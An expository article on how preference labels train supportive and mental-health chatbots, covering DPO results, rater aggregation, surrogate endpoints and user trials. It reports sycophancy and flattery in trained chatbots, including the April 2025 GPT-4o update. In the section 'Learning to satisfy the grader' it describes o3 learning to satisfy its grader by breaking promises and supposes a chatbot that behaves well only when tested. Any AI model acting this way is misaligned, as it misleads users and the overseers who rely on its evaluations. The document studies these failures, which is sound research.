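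Two replies formed a preference pair only if their overall scores differed by at least one point. Each message had four replies, which can form six pairs, so the 23,192 training messages had about 139,000 possible pairs. Only 34,329 of these, about a quarter, met the one-point threshold. For testing, the researchers used only the best and worst reply to each message, and even these scored less than one point apart for 29% of the messages.

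A reward model trained on the pairs picked GPT-4o's winner in about 98% of the test pairs. The researchers trained the chatbot itself with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which can work without a separate reward model. DPO takes the earlier formula that links reward gaps to odds and uses it in reverse, calculating the gap from the chatbot's own odds:

rA − rB = β × [ln(trained odds of A over B) − ln(starting odds of A over B)]

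Training adjusts the chatbot until these implied gaps fit the labels. β has the same role as τ in the earlier formula, and the researchers set it to 0.1.

They also ran DPO in rounds. In each round the chatbot wrote eight replies to each of 6,400 messages, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the chatbot trained on these new pairs. GPT-4o then compared the trained chatbot's replies with its own:

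| Chatbot (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | Win rate against GPT-4o, any length | Win rate with replies of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the PsyCoPref pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| DPO in rounds, with the reward model | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Longer replies explain the whole lead of the chatbot trained only on the original pairs. The chatbot trained in rounds kept most of its lead when the replies compared were similar in length.

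### What the therapists' check shows

Two professional psychotherapists judged 200 of the pairs and agreed with each other on 174. One matched GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, so GPT-4o can usually identify the better reply when one is clearly better. If every judgment was a choice of one reply over the other, both therapists agreed with GPT-4o on 164 pairs, both disagreed with it on 10 (5%), and they split on the remaining 26.

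Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, because the one-point rule removed most pairs of similar quality. Therapists can easily agree that a decent reply is better than a poor one, even if they would disagree about two decent replies. Replies of similar quality are common during training because the reward model has to rank eight replies by the same chatbot, so the therapists' check provides little evidence about those rankings.

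The reward model's 98% accuracy is its rate of agreement with GPT-4o's labels, which the therapists matched 88.5% of the time on average. Like the models of judges that psychologists built, the reward model learned to reproduce its judge, GPT-4o, including any habits that therapists would reject.

GPT-4o supplied the training labels and then judged the trained chatbot's replies against its own. Any bias toward its own writing would have counted against the chatbot. The more serious concern is that the chatbot had been trained to match GPT-4o's preferences. To check, the therapists compared 200 new pairs of replies by the two models. They agreed with GPT-4o in 82.5% of cases and generally preferred the trained chatbot, so the improvement was not limited to GPT-4o's ratings.

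It is harder to know whether the replies would help anyone, because each conversation consisted of one message and one reply, and no client read the reply. In an example the researchers present as a success, the client fears that relatives want to kill them and has refused food in case someone poisoned it. The trained chatbot acknowledges the distress warmly, asks about other symptoms and offers to work on managing the fear. GPT-4o's losing reply is more general. Neither reply suggests seeing a doctor, perhaps because both models were playing the therapist. Choosing the better of two replies cannot penalise an omission they share. The researchers say therapists should review such replies before clients see them.

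### Labels from bystanders, simulations and drafts

Forum votes, like language models, are a cheap source of labels. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, used votes on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people in crisis get replies from other members. They paired very high-scoring comments with very low-scoring ones from the same thread, and added pairs that ranked a popular comment above a draft by their own model. After training on these 4,390 pairs, they had crowdworkers rate the new replies and trained again on 675 pairs from those ratings.

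Crowdworkers rated replies from the first round of training 4.36 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 2.93 for the forum's comments. But replies grew from an average of 239 words after the first round to 331 after the second, and an automatic measure of hopefulness fell slightly after each round. The votes also came from whoever was reading the thread. Many of them may have been through a crisis themselves, which is a reason to value their judgment, but a popular comment may have helped the person who posted very little.

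In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the person seeking help, and preferred whichever reply led this simulated person to express more of certain values, such as self-direction, later in the conversation. They avoided relying on mood alone because software had rated a polite "thank you" as more positive than a message in which someone admitted that change would be hard but committed to it. The same concern reasonably applies to thumbs-up data. However, because the person is simulated, the labels depend on a language model's predictions of how people would react.

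Other researchers have labelled replies according to how they were produced. Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, had a chatbot revise its drafts to suit the user's personality and situation, and labelled the revisions as better. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, labelled replies by human supporters as better than model replies with particular faults, such as a lack of empathy. Three psychologists labelled example faults, and a language model used the examples to find more. The human replies averaged 125 characters and the faulty ones 84, so a chatbot could do well on these pairs partly by writing longer replies.

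### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that gave more influence to users' thumbs-up ratings. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

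OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

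OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a moderate shift in them can reverse the result, even when the ratings stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores Reply B 0.5 higher than Reply A, and users' thumbs ratings score Reply A 1.1 higher than Reply B. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Reply B leads by 0.18. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Reply A leads by 0.14. If τ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of Reply B by about 6 in the first case and the odds of Reply A by about 4 in the second.

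OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small share of users also gave positive results on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

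The trial with users had the same weakness as GPT-4o's evaluation of the PsyCoPref chatbot, because the model was evaluated using the same kind of judgment that had shaped it. If people like flattery, as the experiments on sycophancy suggest, including more users in the trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The testers with doubts were experienced model designers, and OpenAI does not describe them as clinicians. They apparently noticed something because they were comparing the model with an idea of how it should behave, which people can do without a clinical licence.

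The episode is weaker evidence against thumbs-up data itself. OpenAI changed several things at once, describes its explanation as an early assessment, and still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

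### Learning to satisfy the grader

A sycophantic chatbot may simply have learned that agreeable replies earn high scores. Training can also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scored the model's attempts. These versions had no safety training.

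A model that tries to serve its users and one that tries to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as users want what the grader rewards. To tell them apart, the experiment trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The second copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

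The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In other tests, on harmless questions of coding style, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on.

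Most of these tests involved coding, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tried. A chatbot trained on clinicians' preferences may behave differently. But if it did learn to seek reward in this way, it might ask about suicidal thoughts whenever a conversation resembled a test and skip the question otherwise. Better raters would then be of limited help, because the chatbot would do the right thing in every conversation they rated, and the clinicians' labels could all be correct without revealing the problem.

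### Voting and averaging

A developer who uses more than one rater has to decide how to combine their labels. The simplest way is a majority vote, which gives each pair of responses one label. This discards the size of the majority, so a three-to-two vote trains the reward model in the same way as a five-to-zero vote.

Voting also exaggerates the majority. If 60% of clinicians prefer Reply A, a random panel of five will choose it 68% of the time. Over many such pairs, the reward gap implied by the labels grows from 0.41 to 0.77, before training has any further effect. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that models trained on majority labels for hate speech were overconfident on the posts that people disagreed about. Reward models may behave the same way, but this is still a hypothesis.

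A small panel may have no majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons of general chatbot replies, each labelled by two experts and two crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so the "expert majority" depended on the tie-breaking rule about half the time. Experts and crowdworkers also differed widely on individual comparisons, yet both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order. The choice of raters can therefore seem unimportant when a developer only wants to find the best chatbot, but it can matter a great deal when the chatbot learns from each label.

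A developer can instead keep every vote, so that the reward model learns from the proportions. This avoids the exaggeration but ignores how much each rater cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer a reply to each of the alternatives. Its example is a college advice chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly pleases most users and badly hurts a few.

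Suppose 80% of raters find Reply A better by 0.1 points and 20% find Reply B better by 2 points. Pooled comparisons favour Reply A by four to one, which gives it a reward 1.4 higher than Reply B's. The average of the raters' scores favours Reply B by 0.32. However, averaging gives more weight to raters who use the whole scale than to those who stay near the middle. Raters who know this could exaggerate their scores to sway the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences in comparisons.

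### Two camps of equal size

Pooling labels works worst when raters split into opposing camps. Suppose 50 clinicians firmly believe that a supportive chatbot should comfort people and leave their friendships alone, and another 50 firmly believe that it should encourage people to see friends. If the first camp always chooses Reply A and the second always chooses Reply B, the pooled reward gap between the two replies is zero, as it would be if 100 clinicians with no opinion tossed a coin.

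A gap of zero leaves the chatbot's existing tendency in place, so the first camp gets the reply it prefers if the chatbot already favoured Reply A. Recruitment can also decide which reply the chatbot favours. If 55 clinicians come from the first camp and 45 from the second, the gap is 0.2, and training with τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of Reply A by about 7.

Pooled comparisons can also hide a compromise. Let Reply C comfort the user and then ask what makes talking to the chatbot easier. Both camps think it is good, though not as good as their favourite:

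| | Score from first camp | Score from second camp | Average score | Lowest score | Average share of raters preferring it to each alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Reply B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Reply C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The clinicians split 50 to 50 on every comparison between two of these replies, so the reward model cannot learn from the comparisons that Reply C is the only one nobody objects to, though the scores make this clear. A developer who collects only anonymous comparisons of these replies loses this information and cannot recover it by hiring more clinicians from both camps.

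### Separate reward models

If the developer knows which camp each label came from, it can train a reward model for each camp. Suppose 95% of each camp's labels favour the reply its members tend to prefer. One reward model would then score Reply A about 2.9 higher than Reply B, and the other would score Reply B higher by the same amount, whereas the pooled model scored them equally. Jafari and colleagues propose something like this for clinicians with different outlooks.

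The developer still has to combine several rewards to train one chatbot. It could add them up with weights, but equal weights bring the gap between Reply A and Reply B back to zero. It could instead choose the reply whose lowest score from any group is highest, which is Reply C in the table. This is an idea behind MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews. The rule gives a very small group as much influence as a large one, so someone has to decide which groups count.

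Developers can also separate labels by criterion instead of by who supplies them. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had recently had a mental health disorder, and 63% said empathy matters most in therapy. The researchers created written profiles of 150 respondents and had GPT-5 rank replies while role-playing 100 of them. The labels therefore came from a language model, although people with lived experience supplied the priorities.

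A chatbot trained only on the empathy labels won 93.6% of its comparisons with other models on empathy and 47.8% on safety. Adding a reward model for safety lowered its empathy win rate to 77.6% and raised its safety win rate to 62.6%. The developer could see this tradeoff because it had kept empathy and safety separate. With four more criteria, the chatbot's lead over the untrained model on safety was small and no longer statistically significant, so each added criterion may dilute the others.

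GPT-5 also judged these comparisons, using the remaining 50 profiles. When clinicians compared the chatbot trained on all six criteria with the untrained one, they generally preferred the trained one, but they hardly agreed beyond chance on which reply was better overall (a kappa of 0.05). Where most clinicians preferred one chatbot, GPT-5 made the same choice 70% of the time. However, it chose the trained chatbot in every one of these cases, so the match doesn't show that GPT-5 can tell when clinicians would prefer the untrained one.

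### Predicting the spread, or writing rules

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for a reply instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on labels from raters who had looked for helpful replies and raters who had looked for harmless ones, and it predicted wider ranges where the two aims conflicted. A developer can then favour replies for which even the low end of the range is acceptable. In the researchers' experiments, this made the reward model much less likely to favour replies that a chatbot gave after users had tricked it into ignoring its safety rules.

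Some reward models, including those in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), predict an average and a standard deviation. Reply A in the table would get an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, which could also describe raters whose opinions are spread smoothly around the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that raters' scores often form clusters, and presents a reward model that can predict several peaks. But even from a perfect prediction of two peaks, a developer learns only that raters disagree. A rule that avoids low scores might also reward bland replies that nobody dislikes or finds helpful.

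With written rules, clinicians, users and developers argue about what a good reply should do before any replies are labeled, and a language model then applies the resulting rules to every reply. PsyCoPref works this way, and anyone can read its seven principles and object to them. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes a way for clinicians to help train the model that judges replies. When the model's rating is uncertain, clinicians pick the best of its candidate ratings, and the model trains on their choices.

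The formula for combining scores can matter as much as the wording of the rules. PsyCoPref gives its seven principles equal weight, so a reply that scores 1 for avoiding harm and 5 on everything else averages 4.43, while one that scores 5 for avoiding harm and 3 on everything else averages 3.29. The gap is more than one point, so the pair would enter the dataset with the harmful reply marked as the better one. In VERA-MH, the worst behaviour decides the rating, so a reply's strengths can't offset dangerous behaviour.

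### Keeping real disagreement and removing noise

*Moving Beyond Medical Exam Questions* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduces MENTAT, a dataset designed to preserve disagreement. Part of it covers 57 deliberately ambiguous questions about psychiatric practice, such as whether to admit someone to hospital against their will. Eight psychiatrists rated each of five possible answers from 0 to 100, with about 11.5 sets of ratings per question.

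The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons and fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater a prefers answer i to answer j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γa + αa(βi − βj))))

Here βi and βj are the strengths of the two answers, αa reflects how sharply a psychiatrist separates answers, and γa is an offset that accounts for the psychiatrist's other rating habits. If two answers differ in strength by 1 and the offset is zero, a psychiatrist with an αa of 0.5 prefers the stronger answer 62% of the time, and a psychiatrist with an αa of 2 prefers it 88% of the time. The final label is a set of probabilities for the five answers. The researchers kept questions on which the psychiatrists disagreed, even when agreement was slightly worse than chance, but one of the experts set the probabilities of plainly wrong answers to zero.

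MENTAT is a small dataset for testing models, and these questions concern triage and medical records, not supportive replies. Developers could still use the method for preference labels. It removes much of the difference in strictness that made the three psychiatrists look so far apart, and it distinguishes contested answers from wrong ones. But the final probabilities don't show which raters hold which view. Two equal camps would appear only as an even split, so developers would also need to keep the individual ratings.

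Other disagreement isn't worth preserving. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves. One rater had scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording. Such raters may have no settled view, or may respond to whatever stands out at that moment. The paper lists emotional support among the subjects on which this is likely.

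Raters who contradict themselves can also lean in one direction, so their effect on the labels may not average out. In one dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of the prompts, so a developer who had not checked for consistency would have trained on the opposite label for those prompts.

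The new labels are not necessarily better. A rater who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room for inconsistency, so the filter may partly select harsh raters instead of careful ones. The psychiatrist who gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries would probably pass a consistency test. The test also doesn't detect when raters consistently use different meanings of a word, such as one taking "helpful" to mean comforting and another practical. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model. Still, having raters score some replies twice would be an easy way to find out how much of a disagreement is noise before building a reward model for each side.

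### Who chooses between the outlooks

Once a developer has separated the camps, someone must decide which of them the chatbot follows. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three alternatives to choosing just one. The chatbot could present the range of reasonable views, let people steer it toward one, or give each answer as often as the population would. Presenting a range of professional opinions would give little comfort to someone who has stopped seeing friends. Matching the population would leave it to chance whether a particular user gets Reply A or Reply B.

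The remaining option is steering, which requires someone to choose the model's outlook. A clinic that offers the chatbot to its patients could choose the outlook that suits them and take responsibility for the choice. Users could also choose, and OpenAI has said that it wants to let people pick from several default personalities. But users who want flattery could then pick a flattering outlook, which brings back the problem with thumbs-up data. Many people will also never open the settings, so the developer will in effect choose for them by setting the default.

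How far a developer should defer to raters depends on why it asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time for, and it may overrule them when they get its view wrong. They can provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a reply is dangerous, in which case their knowledge matters and agreement among them suggests they are right. Or they can have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public might, in which case disagreement is normal and a fair vote can settle it. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate questions and choosing the role that suits each.

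Clinicians have a strong claim to provide evidence about danger, but it is much less clear why they should decide whether an AI ought to mention a lonely adult's friends every time that person wants company. If clinicians are evenly split on this, a developer that follows either half is making its own choice and should say so, rather than present the result as what clinicians prefer.

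## How to check labels against what happens to users

A developer with an evenly split panel could try to find out which half's labels do users more good. The test is whether people who use the chatbot that raters score higher end up better off than people who use the lower-scoring one. This kind of test has a long history in medicine, because doctors often judge a treatment by something they can measure early, such as blood pressure, long before they know whether patients live longer.

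### Labels as surrogate endpoints

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an early measure that stands in for the result that matters, and it can fail badly. In a trial of over 1,700 patients in the late 1980s, drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. Cardiologists had expected the drugs to save lives because people who have these extra heartbeats are more likely to die.

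A preference label is a surrogate for the user's later wellbeing. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates, which *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, sets out. Applied to chatbots, it requires the label to predict how users do, and to capture everything about the chatbot that affects them:

P(outcome | label, chatbot) = P(outcome | label)

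In other words, people whose conversations earned the same label should do equally well on average, whichever chatbot they used.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, describes Prentice's criteria as important in theory but of limited use in practice. One problem is that a single trial rarely has enough participants to confirm them. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a good surrogate should predict a treatment's effect on the main outcome. Researchers can check this by pooling several trials and testing whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

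A developer could do the same with pairs of chatbots. For each pair, it would calculate the difference in average label and the difference in average user outcome, then correlate the two across pairs. This takes many trials. With ten pairs, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. A company that runs a trial with every major update could accumulate these trials over several years, but no company could do so before its first release.

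### How a valid label can mislead

A label can track outcomes honestly across individual users and still make a chatbot worse when the developer trains on it. In an invented example, two qualities raise a conversation's score: how well the chatbot understands the user, and how much it flatters them. One standard deviation of either adds one point. A standard deviation of understanding also improves the user's PHQ-9 score four weeks later by 3 points, whereas a standard deviation of flattery worsens it by 1.5. The two qualities vary independently, and changes in the PHQ-9 have a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The correlation between score and improvement is then

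(3 − 1.5) / (√2 × 6.2) = 0.17

This correlation matches the one between experts' competence ratings and client outcomes in the simpler psychotherapy studies, so the label looks about as good as a respectable clinical measure.

Now the developer trains the chatbot to score highly. Flattery is easier to produce than understanding, so training raises flattery by two standard deviations and understanding by only half of one. The average score rises by 2.5 points. The effect on users' improvement is

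3 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 2 = −1.5 points

so they do worse than before.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that it can arise even in randomised trials, because unmeasured factors can still affect both the surrogate and the outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and among people with the same surrogate value, treated people must do no worse than untreated people.

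The example does not meet the last condition. Among conversations that score 2 points above the old chatbot's average, users of the old chatbot improve by 1.5 points more than usual, while users of the trained chatbot improve by about 1.9 points less than usual, because more of the trained chatbot's score comes from flattery. The developer can discover this only by collecting outcomes from people who use the trained chatbot, because data on the old one would look reassuring no matter how much was collected.

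### Rating logged conversations

The cheapest way to check raters is to have them rate conversations that have already taken place. Consenting users fill in a questionnaire at the start and again four weeks later. During those weeks, they rate their own conversations at the time, and the developer keeps the conversations. Clinicians, laypeople, people with lived experience and a language model then rate the same sample of conversations without seeing the questionnaires. For each group of raters, including the users, the developer calculates how closely the ratings track users' improvement on the questionnaire, after adjusting for their starting scores.

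The number of users needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r)]² + 3

For a correlation of 0.17, this gives about 270 users. Showing that one group's ratings correlate more strongly with improvement than another's takes far more users. If users' ratings correlate at 0.25 with improvement, clinicians' at 0.17, and the two sets of ratings at 0.5 with each other, the developer would need about 1,150 users to detect the difference.

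These figures may be optimistic for written support. The German trials that Heinrich and colleagues analysed are a useful precedent, because clients filled in the PHQ-9 before almost every module. Differences between therapists explained at most 0.7% of symptom change. A rating that captured those differences perfectly would therefore have a correlation of at most √0.007, or 0.08, with improvement, and detecting a correlation of that size would take about 1,100 clients. Messages by the same therapist also vary, so ratings of individual messages could correlate more strongly with improvement.

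As in therapy, some of the correlation may come from hopeful users who would have improved anyway. To check for this, the developer could show a second set of clinicians only the users' messages and ask them to predict improvement. If their predictions are as accurate as the ratings of full conversations, those ratings probably contain little information about the chatbot's replies.

This design is therefore better for ruling out raters than for choosing the best ones. If a study is large enough to detect a connection between raters' scores and users' later improvement but finds none, there is little reason to think those raters know what helps. Even when scores do track improvement, researchers still need to test a chatbot trained on those raters' labels.

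### Randomising users to differently trained chatbots

To check labels against what happens to users, the developer starts with one model and one set of reply pairs. Clinicians, users, people with lived experience and a language model each label every pair, and the developer trains a separate chatbot on each group's labels with identical settings. It then randomly assigns new users to one of the four chatbots without telling them which. It compares their wellbeing after one month and after three months. Random assignment spreads hopeful users roughly evenly across the chatbots, so their hopefulness is unlikely to explain a difference in wellbeing. Because the chatbots have already learned from the labels, the results also include the effects of any flattery or other tricks the labels reward.

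Effects here are likely to be small. Comparing two groups with 80% power requires about

n per group = 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between them in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2, at which a random user of the better chatbot does better than a random user of the other 56% of the time, requires about 390 people per group. A difference of 0.1 requires 1,570. Comparing all four chatbots with each other means six comparisons, and a simple correction for this raises the 390 to about 600. If 15% of users drop out, the developer has to recruit about 710 for each chatbot.

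Adjusting for starting scores can greatly reduce the number of people needed. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7, this adjustment removes about half of the unexplained variation, so 800 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is an example of such planning. A Google DeepMind team tested whether personalised chatbots change how people seek advice about relationships. The team aimed for 380 people in each of three groups, which would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 after allowing for multiple tests. It ended up with 992 people in total, and the trial lasted only five days.

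A trial of this kind compares whole chatbots, so it cannot show which replies made the difference. Chance may also affect the result, because two chatbots trained on the same labels can turn out somewhat differently. It would be safer to train several on each group's labels and spread users among them. The result also goes out of date quickly, since labels that helped one model may be useless for the next, which may already do what those raters wanted.

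### Asking again weeks later

Users can rate a conversation a second time, as the shoppers did with the chatbot once they knew the outcome. For example, they could reread the conversation three weeks later, report what they had done since, and rate it again. The developer could then train on the later rating or compare the two ratings to find replies that users tend to regret.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) showed that following up with users is feasible. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later, and 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice.

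People who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The gap was just as large in the control group, where people had talked about hobbies, and wellbeing at follow-up was the same in both groups. The higher ratings are therefore not good evidence that the advice worked. Perhaps acting on any suggestion makes people feel better, or people who were ready to make a change were more likely both to act and to improve. A later rating is better informed than an immediate one, but it still depends on the user's guess about what would have happened without the advice.

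Later ratings do correct for novelty. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to act like a friend, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Labels from first conversations would therefore have overstated how much people would like a friendlier chatbot a month later.

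However, a month with a chatbot can change what people want from it. In the same trial, friendlier versions made people sadder about conversations ending and keener on AI companionship in future. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Shi and colleagues likewise found that talking to an AI shifts preferences toward AI. If researchers ask these users again, the chatbot will already have influenced their answers.

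Outside paid studies, another problem is users who don't answer the follow-up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and invited them back about a year later. Only 37% returned. If 60% of those who returned had benefited but only 30% of the others had, the follow-up would show a 60% success rate when the true rate was about 41%. The paper applies a statistical correction for this, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who did not return.

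Liang and colleagues avoided the wait in their shopping experiment by training on simulated outcomes. A simulator can easily check whether a television has the right resolution. For emotional support, it would have to predict whether a neglected friend will answer a message, which is close to the forecasting problem that human raters fail at.

### Trials of supportive chatbots

The existing trials measure how users fare, but none of the trials described here randomly assigned people to chatbots trained on different raters' labels.

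The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built by fine-tuning a language model on expert-curated therapy dialogues. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes the trial, by Heinz and colleagues (2025), in detail. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, and put the rest on a waiting list. PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Four weeks after the treatment phase, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Seven of the 210 participants dropped out.

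A difference of 3.5 points is substantial. But participants knew whether they were getting treatment, and the comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows that Therabot, combined with staff monitoring and participants' expectations, did better than no treatment. Staff read every reply after Therabot sent it. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The expert dialogues may have contributed to the result, but the trial can't show whether they did, because no group used a chatbot trained on anything else.

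People on the waiting list improved over 40% as much as people using Therabot, but a before-and-after study without a control group would have credited all of the users' improvement to the chatbot. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, tracked before-and-after changes over users' first four weeks with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the team work for the company that makes Ash. They usefully measured daily functioning and checked for inflated self-regard, but changes within the same people cannot show what Ash contributed.

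Trials that compare one chatbot with another are more relevant to labels:

| Trial | People and length | Groups compared | Effect on users | Stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210, four weeks plus four of follow-up | Therabot, waiting list | PHQ-9 fell 3.5 points more with Therabot | 97% |
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text or voice ChatGPT, on different topics | Small differences in loneliness and dependence | Final sample of 981 |
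| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | More or less friendly versions of one model | No difference in emotional or social health | 89% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302, one chat | Personal advice, talk about hobbies | No difference in wellbeing after two to three weeks | About 95% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Less satisfaction with social life than with the neutral chatbot | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |

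*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by MIT and OpenAI in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On average they became very slightly less lonely, but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to chat, so their usage may be a symptom of loneliness as much as a cause.

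The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that differences between label sources could be very hard to detect. It compared chatbots ranging from cold and formal to openly affectionate, yet the difference in emotional health between users of the friendlier and colder versions was zero, with a confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. Chatbots trained on clinicians' and users' labels would probably differ less than those versions did. By the formula above, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, or roughly 3,200 with a good adjustment for starting scores.

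*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing that what users prefer can differ from what is good for them. Participants discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o in 12 sessions. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Their main reason was that it understood them best, and they were no more likely than the other participants to cite useful advice.

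A developer who trained on those 500 choices would therefore have moved their model toward the version that left people less content with their friends and family, though only by a fifth of a standard deviation. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, mood did not differ between the groups, and people spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues picked dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

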